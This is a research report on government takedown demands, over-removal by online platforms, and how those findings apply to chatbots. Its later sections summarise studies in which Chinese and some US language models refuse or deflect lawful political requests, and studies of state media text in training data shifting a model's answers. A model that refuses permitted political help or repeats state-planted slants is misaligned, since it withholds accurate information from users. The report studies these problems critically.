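In 2003, researchers from Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one with a large internet provider in the United States and one with a provider in Britain. The book's copyright had expired long before. *Study* (2004), by the European digital rights group EDRi, notes that the researchers' website described the text as freely available. The researchers then complained of copyright infringement on behalf of the John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation, which they had invented.

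Ahlert (2004), one of the researchers, recalls in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider took the page down almost immediately, while the American one replied with detailed questions and asked for a declaration of good faith. The researchers stopped before making a false declaration, so the American provider might have removed the page if they had continued. The test covered only one provider in each country, so it can't show whether the law or the company's own policy caused the different responses.

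*The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes a larger test that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom ran with ten providers in 2004. The group posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli with a note that it was in the public domain. It then complained from a Hotmail address under the name of an invented legal adviser. Seven providers removed the text.

The fastest provider took three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". Two others asked the complainant to fill in a form about his identity and evidence. Bits of Freedom returned the forms with a false address, Rotterdam City Hall's telephone number and no new evidence. Both providers then told their customers to remove the page within 48 hours.

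Of the ten providers, only XS4ALL showed any sign of having read the page. It saw that the copyright had expired and rejected the complaint. UPC refused because it distrusted the Hotmail address, and Freeler kept the page online only because it never dealt with the complaint.

Both tests used only false complaints, so a provider that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly. The tests show that providers sometimes remove material carelessly, but they do not measure how often real complaints are false or how much illegal material stays online. The invented Dutch customer also never replied to the providers, whereas a real author might have pointed out the mistake.

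### Dara's seven notices in India

In 2011, Indian rules gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint from an affected person. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent deliberately flawed notices to seven prominent companies, and six of them removed the material. Several removed more than the notice had asked for:

- A news site received a complaint about one comment on the proposed state of Telangana and deleted all 15 comments below the article.
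- Another news site deleted eight comments about legalising gambling when the notice had named one.
- A search engine replied that the rules did not apply to it, but still removed three gambling-related websites with more than 2,000 pages each. One of the sites only published papers on the mathematics of gambling.

The site that deleted eight comments refused to remove its own news article about gambling, saying that the article presented views on a public issue. The same argument would have protected the comments. Dara concludes that companies use their limited legal resources on the material they value most.

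Only one company, an online shop, refused outright. Dara had complained that a brand of nappies could "harm minors" by causing rashes, and the shop's lawyers called the notice frivolous.

The figure of six out of seven may overstate the number of separate decisions to remove content. One company rejected the notice, but the links disappeared from its search results anyway, possibly because it bought those results from another company in the test. The sample is also small, and Dara deliberately wrote defective notices, so the result is not an error rate for ordinary complaints.

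Where the study gives a time, companies removed the material between about two and 12 days after the notice, while the shop refused within 36 hours. Dara argues that 36 hours is too short to examine a complaint, which is plausible, but most of these companies took longer and still removed lawful material. Fear of liability and vague rules probably mattered more than the deadline. India's three-hour limit is much shorter, but it applies to orders from courts and officials, so we can't predict from Dara's results how companies will respond to it.

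### Audits of real copyright complaints

Tests with invented complaints need to be supplemented with studies of real ones, because a company's error rate depends on how many of the complaints it receives are unfounded. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million copyright requests sent over six months, most of them to Google's web search. They and a team of law students examined each sampled request by hand.

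In 4.2% of the requests, the material targeted for removal clearly did not match the copyrighted work. Applied to all 108 million requests, that would be about 4.5 million, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. Another 28.4% were doubtful for other reasons. Some did not properly identify the work or the copy, and 7.3% of all requests concerned uses that US law might permit as fair use. A doubtful request isn't necessarily unfounded, since only a court could settle many of the fair use questions.

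Most of the doubtful requests probably succeeded. Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid* reports that Google acted on 97.5% of copyright notices. That rate covers all notices, however, and Google may have rejected faulty requests more often than sound ones.

Google Image Search received far fewer requests than web search, but 70.2% of them were questionable. One person sent about 53% of the total, and none of those were real copyright complaints. Without that person's requests, 36.8% were still questionable. Image Search senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, while the web search requests appeared to come from automated systems. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that human senders are worse on average, but that automation produces too many requests for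 meaningful human review.

Google helped fund the research, though the researchers state that it had no say in the methods or results. They also interviewed or surveyed nearly three dozen online companies and senders of requests. Most of the companies still received few requests and had people review them, so the millions of automated requests to Google are not typical of the whole system.

An audit of requests about Israeli websites had more favourable results. According to Keller's overview, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined 9,890 web addresses in requests to Google. Two-thirds concerned people's reputations rather than copyright, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringements and only 5% targeted uses that were probably lawful. A company could have avoided much of the problem by checking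 who sent the requests, without examining every page.

### Deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden

Copyright complaints are a poor guide to political speech. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that advocates free expression, offers a closer comparison. Researchers collected 1,276,731 comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels during two weeks in the summer of 2023 and recorded which disappeared. Legal experts then judged whether deleted comments had broken national law.

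| Country | Facebook comments deleted | Legal share of those examined | YouTube comments deleted | Legal share of those examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

More than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion that contained no attack or hate speech. The 87.5–99.7% of deletions that removed lawful comments were not necessarily mistakes, because a lawful comment can be spam or break a page's own rules. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each comment.

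At the time, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content, some of which had to come down within 24 hours. The Future of Free Speech suggests that these fines may explain why lawful comments made up such a large share of German deletions. The table only partly supports this explanation, because YouTube comments disappeared most often in Germany, but Facebook comments disappeared about half as often there as in France.

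An earlier study in Denmark, where the NetzDG did not apply, also weakens the explanation. It found that only 1.1% of the comments removed from five media organisations' Facebook pages were illegal, close to the German result. Most online comments are probably lawful, so most deleted comments will be too unless moderators choose very carefully.

Only 3.4% of all the comments in the study disappeared, which is evidence against the idea that platforms delete on a massive scale. Meta reported that it had itself found 88.8–94.8% of the content it acted on between April and September 2023, so most of its moderation does not begin with a complaint or an order. The study did not count illegal comments that stayed online, so it can't show whether faster or stricter rules would have removed more of them.

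Some companies' transparency reports give the share of requests that the company accepted, but Keller considers them a poor guide to whether the requests were valid. A platform that reports removing only a fifth of the posts people complained about, for example, may have reviewed them carefully, received many bad complaints or overlooked illegal posts.

### Appeals and the maze experiment

In a 2020 French government survey, which Keller's overview summarises, 58% of people who had had an upload blocked challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. About a third of the people with a blocked upload therefore had their latest one restored. The true share of mistakes could be higher, because some people with a good case never complained.

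Users seem to file formal appeals rarely. Fiala and Husovec (2022) report in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* that users often contest fewer than 1% of removals through the procedure that copyright law provides. In 2019, Jon Penney surveyed 1,296 people about hypothetical takedowns, and only 34% said they would challenge one they believed was wrong. An appeal takes effort, and someone who loses a copyright dispute may owe damages.

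Fiala and Husovec tested whether a better appeal procedure would change how companies decide. They recruited 148 students for a game with financial rewards that worked as follows:

1. One student played the company and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. "Yes" stood for removing a post and "no" for keeping it, although the instructions did not mention online content.
2. Another student played the author of the post. The author had more time to study the maze and lost money if the company answered "yes".
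3. The author could pay to object, but the objection took effect only a quarter of the time. The company could then change its answer.
4. In one of the two groups, an author whose objection had failed could also pay to go to an outside appeal body, which always gave the correct answer. If the author won, the company had to pay compensation.

A company risked losing its earnings from several rounds if it wrongly answered "no," but not if it wrongly answered "yes." Platforms likewise rarely face a penalty for deleting a lawful post.

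The students who played the company learned to remove too much. Without the outside appeal body, the share of wrong decisions rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and 72% of the mistakes in those last 15 rounds were wrongful removals. The table compares the two groups in the last 15 rounds.

| Result | No outside appeal | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were wrongful removals | 30% | 19% |
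| First decisions that wrongly kept a post | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that authors contested | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

The appeal body made wrongful removals less common, but companies also seemed to keep more posts that they should have removed. Their first decisions were not significantly more accurate overall. Most of the improvement came from post authors who appealed to a body that could not make mistakes. Real appeal bodies take longer and can make mistakes.

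The outside appeal also lowered companies' average earnings by about 13% and raised authors' by about 13%, with no significant change in the total. The proposed Digital Services Act contained a similar arrangement, in which outside bodies would settle disputes and platforms would reimburse users who won.

In the game, a restored post was worth as much as one that had never been removed. Fiala and Husovec acknowledge that this may not be true of news, which can lose its value if it is not restored promptly.

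### Does a shorter deadline cause more mistakes?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the deadline. Both groups in the maze experiment had 15 seconds. The Dutch providers had to act quickly but had no fixed number of hours, and Dara gave every company the same time limit. Germany's rules combined a deadline with heavy fines. Differences between countries could also come from the pages chosen or how their owners moderate them.

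In Fiala and Husovec's experiment, companies' first decisions on easy mazes were correct 74% of the time with an outside appeal body and 61% without one. On difficult mazes, accuracy was 55–56% in both groups, hardly better than guessing. Fiala and Husovec suggest that the difficult mazes were too hard to solve under time pressure, so a stronger incentive made no difference. Similarly, a short deadline may cause few errors when a reviewer only has to look up a poll closing time, but many when the reviewer has to assess a casualty count.

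Several Dutch providers gave their customers a day or two to respond but did not read the page themselves in that time. Some of the Indian companies took a week or more and still deleted lawful material. A longer deadline would probably have changed little at any of these companies unless they also had a reason to investigate.

A direct test of how deadlines affect wrongful removals would be fairly simple. Researchers could give reviewers the same mix of sound and unfounded orders and randomly assign each reviewer a limit of one hour, three hours or a day. All reviewers would have to face the same penalties. The researchers would count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful removals, since a reviewer who rejected every order would otherwise appear to do well. A developer could run this test on its own past orders.

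### An example with 1,000 orders

No study gives error rates for different deadlines, so this example illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose companies receive 1,000 orders, 100 of them unfounded. A one-day review catches 80 of the unfounded orders, and a one-hour review catches 20. Neither rejects a valid order.

- **Wrongful orders carried out after one day:** 100 − 80 = 20
- **Wrongful orders carried out after one hour:** 100 − 20 = 80
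- **Extra wrongful orders under the faster rule:** 80 − 20 = 60
- **Time gained on valid orders:** 900 × 23 hours = 20,700 hours

The faster rule saves 345 hours of delay on valid orders, or a little over 14 days, for each extra wrongful suppression. If an hour of wrongful suppression does as much harm as an hour of delay on a valid order, the faster rule is better only if companies reverse the extra mistakes within about two weeks, but a mistake that nobody discovers could last for years.

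A delay can do much more harm at some times than at others. A 23-hour delay on election day would make the correction in example A useless. In the same time, a false accusation or a sexualised image can spread too far for a later order to undo the harm. Studies that count only wrongful removals leave out these harms.

The result also depends heavily on how many orders are unfounded. The next table uses the same catch rates of 80% and 20%.

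| Unfounded orders out of 1,000 | Extra wrongful orders under the one-hour rule | Valid orders carried out 23 hours sooner | Valid orders sped up per extra wrongful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 990 | 165 |
| 100 | 60 | 900 | 15 |
| 500 | 300 | 500 | 1.7 |

An election authority that asks for corrections to its own polling hours might belong in the first row, and a ministry that regularly objects to criticism might belong in the last. A single deadline would be too long for the authority's requests or too short for the ministry's.

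The catch rates could also be wrong. If companies never looked at the material, like most of the Dutch providers, a one-day review might catch no more unfounded orders than a one-hour review, and the slower rule would only delay compliance with valid orders.

A company could also obey within an hour and then finish the one-day review. If it reversed the 60 extra mistakes at the end of the day, each would have lasted about 23 hours, for a total of 1,380 hours. That is small compared with the 20,700 hours gained, as long as the change is easy to undo and the company completes the review. For breaking news such as the air strike in example B, however, users may need the answer most during those first 23 hours.

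### Applying the findings to chatbots

Chatbot developers also have an incentive to over-comply. They may be fined or have their service blocked for refusing an order, but they are rarely penalized for suppressing a lawful answer. Commercial interests can discourage over-compliance. Fiala and Husovec note that search engines contest many requests to hide links under the EU's "right to be forgotten", probably because missing results make their product worse. Keller adds that data protection authorities often agree when Google rejects such a request. A chatbot that refused too many questions would also lose users, but few people would leave because it withheld one casualty figure.

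Chatbot developers may be even more likely to remove too much than the companies in Dara's study. A news site can delete one comment and leave the rest, but a developer has to choose which questions and wordings its fix will cover. A broad filter, like OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer", is easier to build than a precise one.

In Dara's test, one news site carried advertisements that changed whenever someone reloaded the page. Dara complained about a gambling advertisement and sent a screenshot, and the site replied with a screenshot of the same page with no gambling advertisement. Both screenshots could be accurate, but neither showed what most visitors saw. An authority and a developer could have the same dispute over a chatbot that words its answers differently each time.

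The site also got its search results from another company, so when Dara asked it to remove three of them, it could only pass the complaint on. A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model could likewise only pass on an order that required a change to the weights, however long the deadline was.

Appeals are harder to apply to chatbots. The maze experiment depended on authors who knew about the removal and had a reason to object. A chatbot's answer has no outside author, and users can't easily notice that a fact is missing. In example B, the journalists who reported 140 deaths might object, but only if they noticed that the chatbot had stopped mentioning their work.

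Takedowns can also affect what people do later. Keller's overview cites a study in which nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts posted 3.2% fewer tweets after a copyright takedown request. In Penney's survey, 59% of people said a takedown would make them less likely to keep using search engines in the same way. These answers were about hypothetical situations, but they suggest that a visible refusal could discourage chatbot users from asking about related subjects.

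Most of these studies use lawfulness to decide whether a removal was wrongful, but that is the wrong test for some chatbot errors. A false closing time may be legal, and a developer should still correct it. If researchers counted every change to a lawful answer as over-compliance, they would count that correction as a mistake. A study of chatbots would have to record whether the new answer was more accurate and whether other answers had changed.

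The number of orders will affect how carefully companies can review them. In interviews by Urban and colleagues, companies that received few complaints usually had people check them, while those that received very large numbers relied on automation. A developer that receives a few orders a week can have someone investigate each one. If governments began sending thousands, it would be under pressure to automate the decisions, as Google did with copyright.

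Government orders also call for different checks from anonymous complaints. UPC refused to act because it could not verify who had sent the email. That check would not stop the demand in example B, because the government did send it. Comparing the complaint with the facts, as XS4ALL did, would be more useful, but only where the facts can be established quickly, as in example A.

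## Misuse of takedown powers and political censorship in chatbots

An urgent demand can come from an impostor or from a real official who wants to silence a critic. Researchers have documented both problems mainly on websites and social networks. For chatbots, the best evidence comes from models whose developers work under permanent censorship rules.

### Forged court orders and false copyright notices

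Google sometimes hides a page from its search results when it receives a court order finding the page defamatory, so some people forge these orders. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, learned of a few falsified requests in 2016 and looked for more. He found over 200 orders that were either forged or probably obtained through deceit, according to the Daily Journal's *UCLA professor uncovers nationwide scams involving fake court orders*. In *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)*, Volokh (2021) writes that the "sheer magnitude and brazenness" of the schemes surprised him.

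Some of the orders were based on fake statements in which the supposed critic retracted the criticism. Calling the court would expose a forged order, but not false evidence behind a real one.

Fraudulent takedown attempts also targeted Volokh's own work. He found an apparent court order to remove a post he had written about an earlier forgery. Someone else sent Google a notice claiming copyright in his article on takedown fraud, as he describes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*.

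Volokh used Lumen, a public database of takedown requests at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It contained about eleven million notices, according to Harvard Law School. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari later found nearly 34,000 copyright notices that appeared to be abusive. The senders had falsely claimed to have published the material first. Many may belong to a single campaign, because a headline on Lumen's blog describes more than 33,000 notices as an apparent attempt to protect one alleged Russian criminal's reputation.

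One false notice removed a Ukrainian news outlet's investigation of a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. Google restored 52,000 links after the Wall Street Journal shared its findings about such notices.

These counts include only the fakes someone recognised, so they don't show what share of all requests are fraudulent. The fakes were discovered because outsiders could read the requests. If a chatbot developer carried out orders without publishing them, outsiders would be much less likely to notice a forgery.

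### Fake emergency requests from government accounts

Police can ask a company for a user's data without waiting for a court order when someone may be in immediate danger. Criminals fake these emergency data requests to obtain private information. In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warned companies that criminals were using hacked US and foreign government email accounts to send them. The FBI had seen more posts about the practice on criminal forums, according to Krebs on Security (2024). One person claimed in March 2024 to have government email addresses from 25 countries.

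A hacked account makes the request look genuine, and CyberInsider explains that the senders also create urgency to get past normal checks. This works partly because a company may be unable to reach the official's office or the court before the deadline, especially at night. Employees may fear that someone will die if they wait, while the harm from trusting an impostor is harder to picture. A claimed emergency also gives the impostor an excuse for missing paperwork.

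Careful checks can still catch fraudulent requests. SecurityWeek describes how PayPal recognised and refused one that was supposedly made under a treaty on legal assistance between countries.

The FBI's warning concerns personal data, so it isn't evidence that impostors have changed a chatbot's answers. But a changed answer might do harm even if it lasted only a few hours. In example A, someone posing as the election authority could give the developer a false closing time for the polls on the morning of the election. The developer could catch this by checking the demand against the authority's website and calling the authority on a number it already had.

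### Turkey's urgent blocking orders

The Turkish association İFÖD records online censorship through its EngelliWeb project. İFÖD's *Digital Lockdown* (2026) counts 1,505,484 websites and domain names that the authorities had blocked by the end of 2025.

That total is a poor measure of political censorship because about two-thirds of the 232,441 domains blocked in 2025 were in the betting or gambling category, according to İFÖD's *Domain Names, URLs, News Articles and Content Blocked from Access in 2025*. Turkish officials also present much of their blocking as action against illegal betting (Daily Sabah, *Türkiye blocks over 84,000 illegal betting websites in 2025*). However, the telecommunications regulator used the label loosely, blocking a statistics site for the video game League of Legends and a domain of the web hosting company Netlify as illegal betting.

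The orders under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which Turkey also used against Grok's account, are more relevant to political speech. İFÖD found that between 2024 and 2025, the number of news articles blocked under Article 8/A rose from 127 to 2,118, and the number of blocked X accounts rose from 20 to 995.

Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on 19 March 2025. As protests spread, the authorities slowed social networks in the city for about 42 hours. Within days, judges ordered blocks on 985 X accounts with a combined 25.8 million followers, according to İFÖD's *Conclusion and General Assessment*. The accounts included those of student groups, women's organisations, journalists and artists. X quickly hid many of them from users in Turkey.

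Orders can also take effect quickly in ordinary times. The journalist İsmail Arı told Expression Interrupted that an article published in the morning sometimes disappears within five or six hours.

A judge's signature did not guarantee careful review. İFÖD found that many of the decisions gave no reasons and used standard wording. The regulator did not attach the judge's decision when it notified news sites, so the sites could not see why they had to remove an article. A company that is used to such notices might also find it harder to recognise a forged one.

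Turkey's Constitutional Court has tried to limit these powers, with little effect. It annulled Article 9 of the same law, which had allowed blocking to protect a person's reputation, and judges stopped using the article in October 2024. Politicians and companies close to the government then sought blocks on national security or privacy grounds, or asked civil courts for injunctions. The Constitutional Court had also found 503 violations in older cases, but the lower courts held no retrial in about 290 of them. Regional appeal courts restrained some civil injunctions, but their decisions took weeks or months.

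In April 2026, Turkey adopted a law that, from 1 November, gives the largest social networks one hour to carry out urgent Article 8/A orders. A network that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. İFÖD campaigns against these powers and has challenged some of them in court, so its conclusions are not neutral, but it cites individual decisions by date and number for many of its examples.

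### India's Sahyog portal

Indian officials send takedown notices to online companies through a government portal called Sahyog. BOOM's *X Plans to Challenge Karnataka Court Ruling on Sahyog Portal* reports that X said in September 2025 that the portal allowed more than two million police officers to request removals. The November 2025 rules later limited orders to senior officials.

X told the Karnataka High Court that it received 29,118 government removal requests between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 (91.49%). LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* explains that X gave these figures to rebut a judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law. The figures cover government requests in general. X had not joined the Sahyog portal, although The Wire reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft had.

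The high compliance rate shows that a company can challenge a takedown system in court while granting more than nine in ten of the government's requests, but not how many of the requests were political or unfounded.

The legal dispute concerns two sections of India's Information Technology Act. Section 69A sets out a formal procedure for blocking content, and section 79 gives companies their safe harbour. X argues that officials use section 79 to avoid that procedure and order removals merely by alleging that content is illegal. The portal's official purpose is to automate notices about unlawful content.

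On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna sided with the government. He said that social media could not remain in a state of "anarchic freedom" (Verdictum, *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*) and rejected X's reliance on American free speech law (Bose, 2025, *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*). X replied that the Bombay High Court had recently found a similar system unconstitutional. *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, a column in The Leaflet, argued that the judgment gave only "lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

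X appealed in November 2025. In March 2026, almost six months after the first ruling, the court asked the government to respond, according to The South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition* (2026). Meanwhile, companies have three hours to obey each new order, so the appeal can't help them decide which ones to question.

### Singapore's directions to critics

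Singapore's ministers use POFMA far less often, and mostly to add corrections. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases since the law took effect. Ministers had issued 146 Correction Directions and 39 Targeted Correction Directions, but had never ordered anyone to stop communicating a statement or ordered an intermediary to disable access to one. They had issued five orders for internet providers to block access to an online location. More than half of the cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19.

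However, critics of the government receive a large share of the directions. The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 Correction Directions by spring 2026, roughly a sixth of the total. SCMP reports that opposition parties have received them too, including during an election campaign.

Some directions target claims about the government's motives. In March 2025, opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam received his tenth Correction Direction, for statements about foreign auxiliary police officers. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the government objected to his claims that these officers have the same powers as regular police and that the government hires them to keep the ruling party in power. Anyone can check the first claim against the law, but the second is about motive, and the government is a poor judge of accusations about its own motives.

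The Online Citizen made a similar objection in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026), after it received a direction in March 2026. It said it would obey but argued that its article had drawn inferences from parliamentary answers and patterns of enforcement. A chatbot that summarised such an article could likewise repeat every underlying fact correctly and still draw a conclusion that a minister called false.

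The government argues that repeat offenders need stronger measures. In March 2026, it required The Online Citizen to publish a printed notice in The Straits Times as well as its online notices. The digital ministry (MDDI) said this was necessary to limit the reach of the falsehoods. It also says that only three of the directions against The Online Citizen led to a court challenge, and that none succeeded. That could mean that most of the directions were sound, or that critics thought suing was too expensive or hopeless.

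In example B, a correction notice below the chatbot's answer would at least preserve the figure of 140, unlike an answer rewritten to give only the government's number.

### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Orders to websites usually name particular material, but Chinese developers are responsible for whatever their models generate, so they must anticipate what the authorities will object to. Providers must also complete a security assessment and register before releasing a service that could influence public opinion.

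In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media, and repeated each question up to 100 times in separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The Meta and OpenAI models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

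Error rates differed less consistently between Chinese and non-Chinese models. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6–10% for the non-Chinese models tested. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. This could be deliberate censorship or an invented answer from a model with little information about him. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

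Most of these models date from 2023, and the newest from 2025, so the percentages do not describe today's chatbots. Pan and Xu also ran most of their tests through APIs. In the consumer version of Ernie Bot, some questions made the service erase the whole conversation.

Chatbots can refuse questions for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models from several countries on questions about political figures, and counted some answers as refusals because the model said it did not know the person. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. But Claude and GPT also refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and Mistral, a French company's model, refused most often in Arabic. So a higher refusal rate in one language is, by itself, weak evidence that a government ordered the refusals.

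### Changing only the country in a request

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a more precise method on newer models. They wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. A model that is cautious about politics in general should refuse all three about equally often.

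The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the setting to Chinese cities, it declined and pointed to official channels.

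The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). This difference held even for campaigns that supported the government, which fits earlier research showing that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. But the models still refused about 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the models, when asked to classify such criticism, correctly recognised 95% of it as not mobilising people, so they could have refused less of it while still refusing requests to organise people.

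For requests in Chinese, the gap between those set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models avoided more questions without openly refusing. Such deflections, like referring the user to an official channel, made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and only 2% in English. An audit that counted only refusals would miss them. In example B, a chatbot could similarly tell users to consult the government's statement without refusing to discuss the air strike.

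The US models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though this pattern was much stronger in the Chinese models. Developers can therefore produce the pattern without being subject to Chinese rules. A broader comparison of political and non-political requests was inconclusive, and the difference between the two countries' models disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out two US models. The comparison within each model is therefore much stronger evidence than the average refusal rates.

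### State influence through training data

Chinese models may avoid political topics because their developers added restrictions, or because the training data already reflected censorship. Pan and Xu tried two ways to separate these explanations. First, they asked the same questions in English and Chinese, since gaps in Chinese-language data should matter most in Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Second, they looked at 30 less sensitive questions and found that the refusal rates of Chinese and non-Chinese models were much closer. Both results suggest that deliberate restrictions played a part, although Pan and Xu caution that the results do not prove regulation caused the refusals.

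A government can also influence a model without contacting its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training data for text that the Chinese state had written or selected. It found matches in 1.64% of all documents and in up to 24% of those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

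The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by further training Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 news articles scripted by the state, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original version almost 80% of the time. State media articles that officials had not scripted had a smaller effect.

Commercial US models showed a similar pattern. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, they found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government about 75% of the time, but close to 50% for questions that did not concern China. Waight and colleagues also tested the languages of 37 countries and found that models tended to give more favourable answers about governments with more control over the media when users asked in the local language. These correlations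 could have other causes, and the companies do not disclose their training data. The experiment on Llama 2 is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the model learned.

This influence normally takes months or years, since the text has to enter a new model's training data, but retrieval can make it much faster. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state media articles and reports that searching state media aimed at foreign readers makes a chatbot's answers differ more between languages. In example B, the government could publish its count of 12 deaths on many websites in many languages. A chatbot might then repeat that number even though the government gave the developer no order.

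### When open weights leave the country

A model downloaded and run abroad stays censored only if the censorship is in its weights rather than in a filter on the developer's servers. The Llama 2 experiment shows that a model's weights can acquire a political slant, but it does not show how Chinese companies restrict their own models.

Liu and colleagues found that the two open-weight models refused more often, on average, when a request concerned China. But the averages combine a Chinese model and an American one. The experiments also did not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the service running them. A clearer test would send the same questions to a company's own service and to an unmodified copy of the same weights on an independent server. If only the company's service refused, the restriction would come from the service rather than the weights.

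Pan and Xu warn that companies outside China may unintentionally spread censorship when they build products on Chinese models. A restriction from a single urgent order is less likely to spread this way at first, because a developer with only hours to respond would probably use a filter or a prompt rather than retrain the model. The restriction could spread later if the developer trained it into the next version.

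### How to detect the effect of one order

Audits of Chinese models measure the combined effect of laws, training data and company choices over years. They can't show which answer changed because of a particular order, or how long the company took to change it. Researchers would need answers from before and after the order to detect such a change.

Suppose researchers asked the chatbot in example B about the air strike 100 times the day before the government's demand, and again the day after. They also asked about a similar strike that no government had complained about. The numbers in this example are invented.

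| Answers that left out the higher death toll | Day before | Day after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed air strike | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +60 points |
| Comparison strike | 12 of 100 | 15 of 100 | +3 points |

The chatbot's answers about the comparison strike changed by 3 percentage points, perhaps because the developer had updated the model. Subtracting that from the 60-point change in its answers about the disputed strike leaves an effect of 57 points. The researchers would also have to check whether the news reports had changed, because a retracted article could produce the same result. Asking other companies' chatbots the same questions would help, since a retraction should affect them too.

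Such a test works only if someone recorded the earlier answers, and few people would think to ask about a particular air strike before a government objected to what chatbots said about it. Even a large and sudden change would not show whether the developer had obeyed an order, given in to informal pressure or acted on its own. To determine that, researchers would need the government's demand and the developer's record of what it changed.

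## Company policies, proposed rules and a procedure for responding

Outsiders could much more easily tell when a government demand had changed a model's answers if companies disclosed the demands they receive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all publish rules or figures about their dealings with officials. But these mainly cover requests for user data and requests to remove web pages and posts, and a change to a model's answers fits neither category well.

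### What the companies publish about government demands

The most relevant written rule is in OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026). A government that wants the company to remove or restrict content must write from an official email address, explain the legal basis and identify the content unambiguously. OpenAI then considers its own usage rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights before it decides what to remove. It reserves the right to tell users about the demand unless the law forbids this.

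These conditions would stop many informal requests, though not an email from a hacked government account. They seem to suit user-created content, since one test is whether the content breaks OpenAI's terms of use. That test makes little sense for a false closing time that ChatGPT wrote. The policy requires more when police want user data in an emergency. Officials must describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for the normal legal process. OpenAI could usefully ask the same of a government that gives it six hours to change an answer.

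OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Using the system prompt in example B to make ChatGPT report only 12 deaths would break this promise. But the promise mentions only system messages, not output filters, and it doesn't bind other companies that build products on OpenAI's models.

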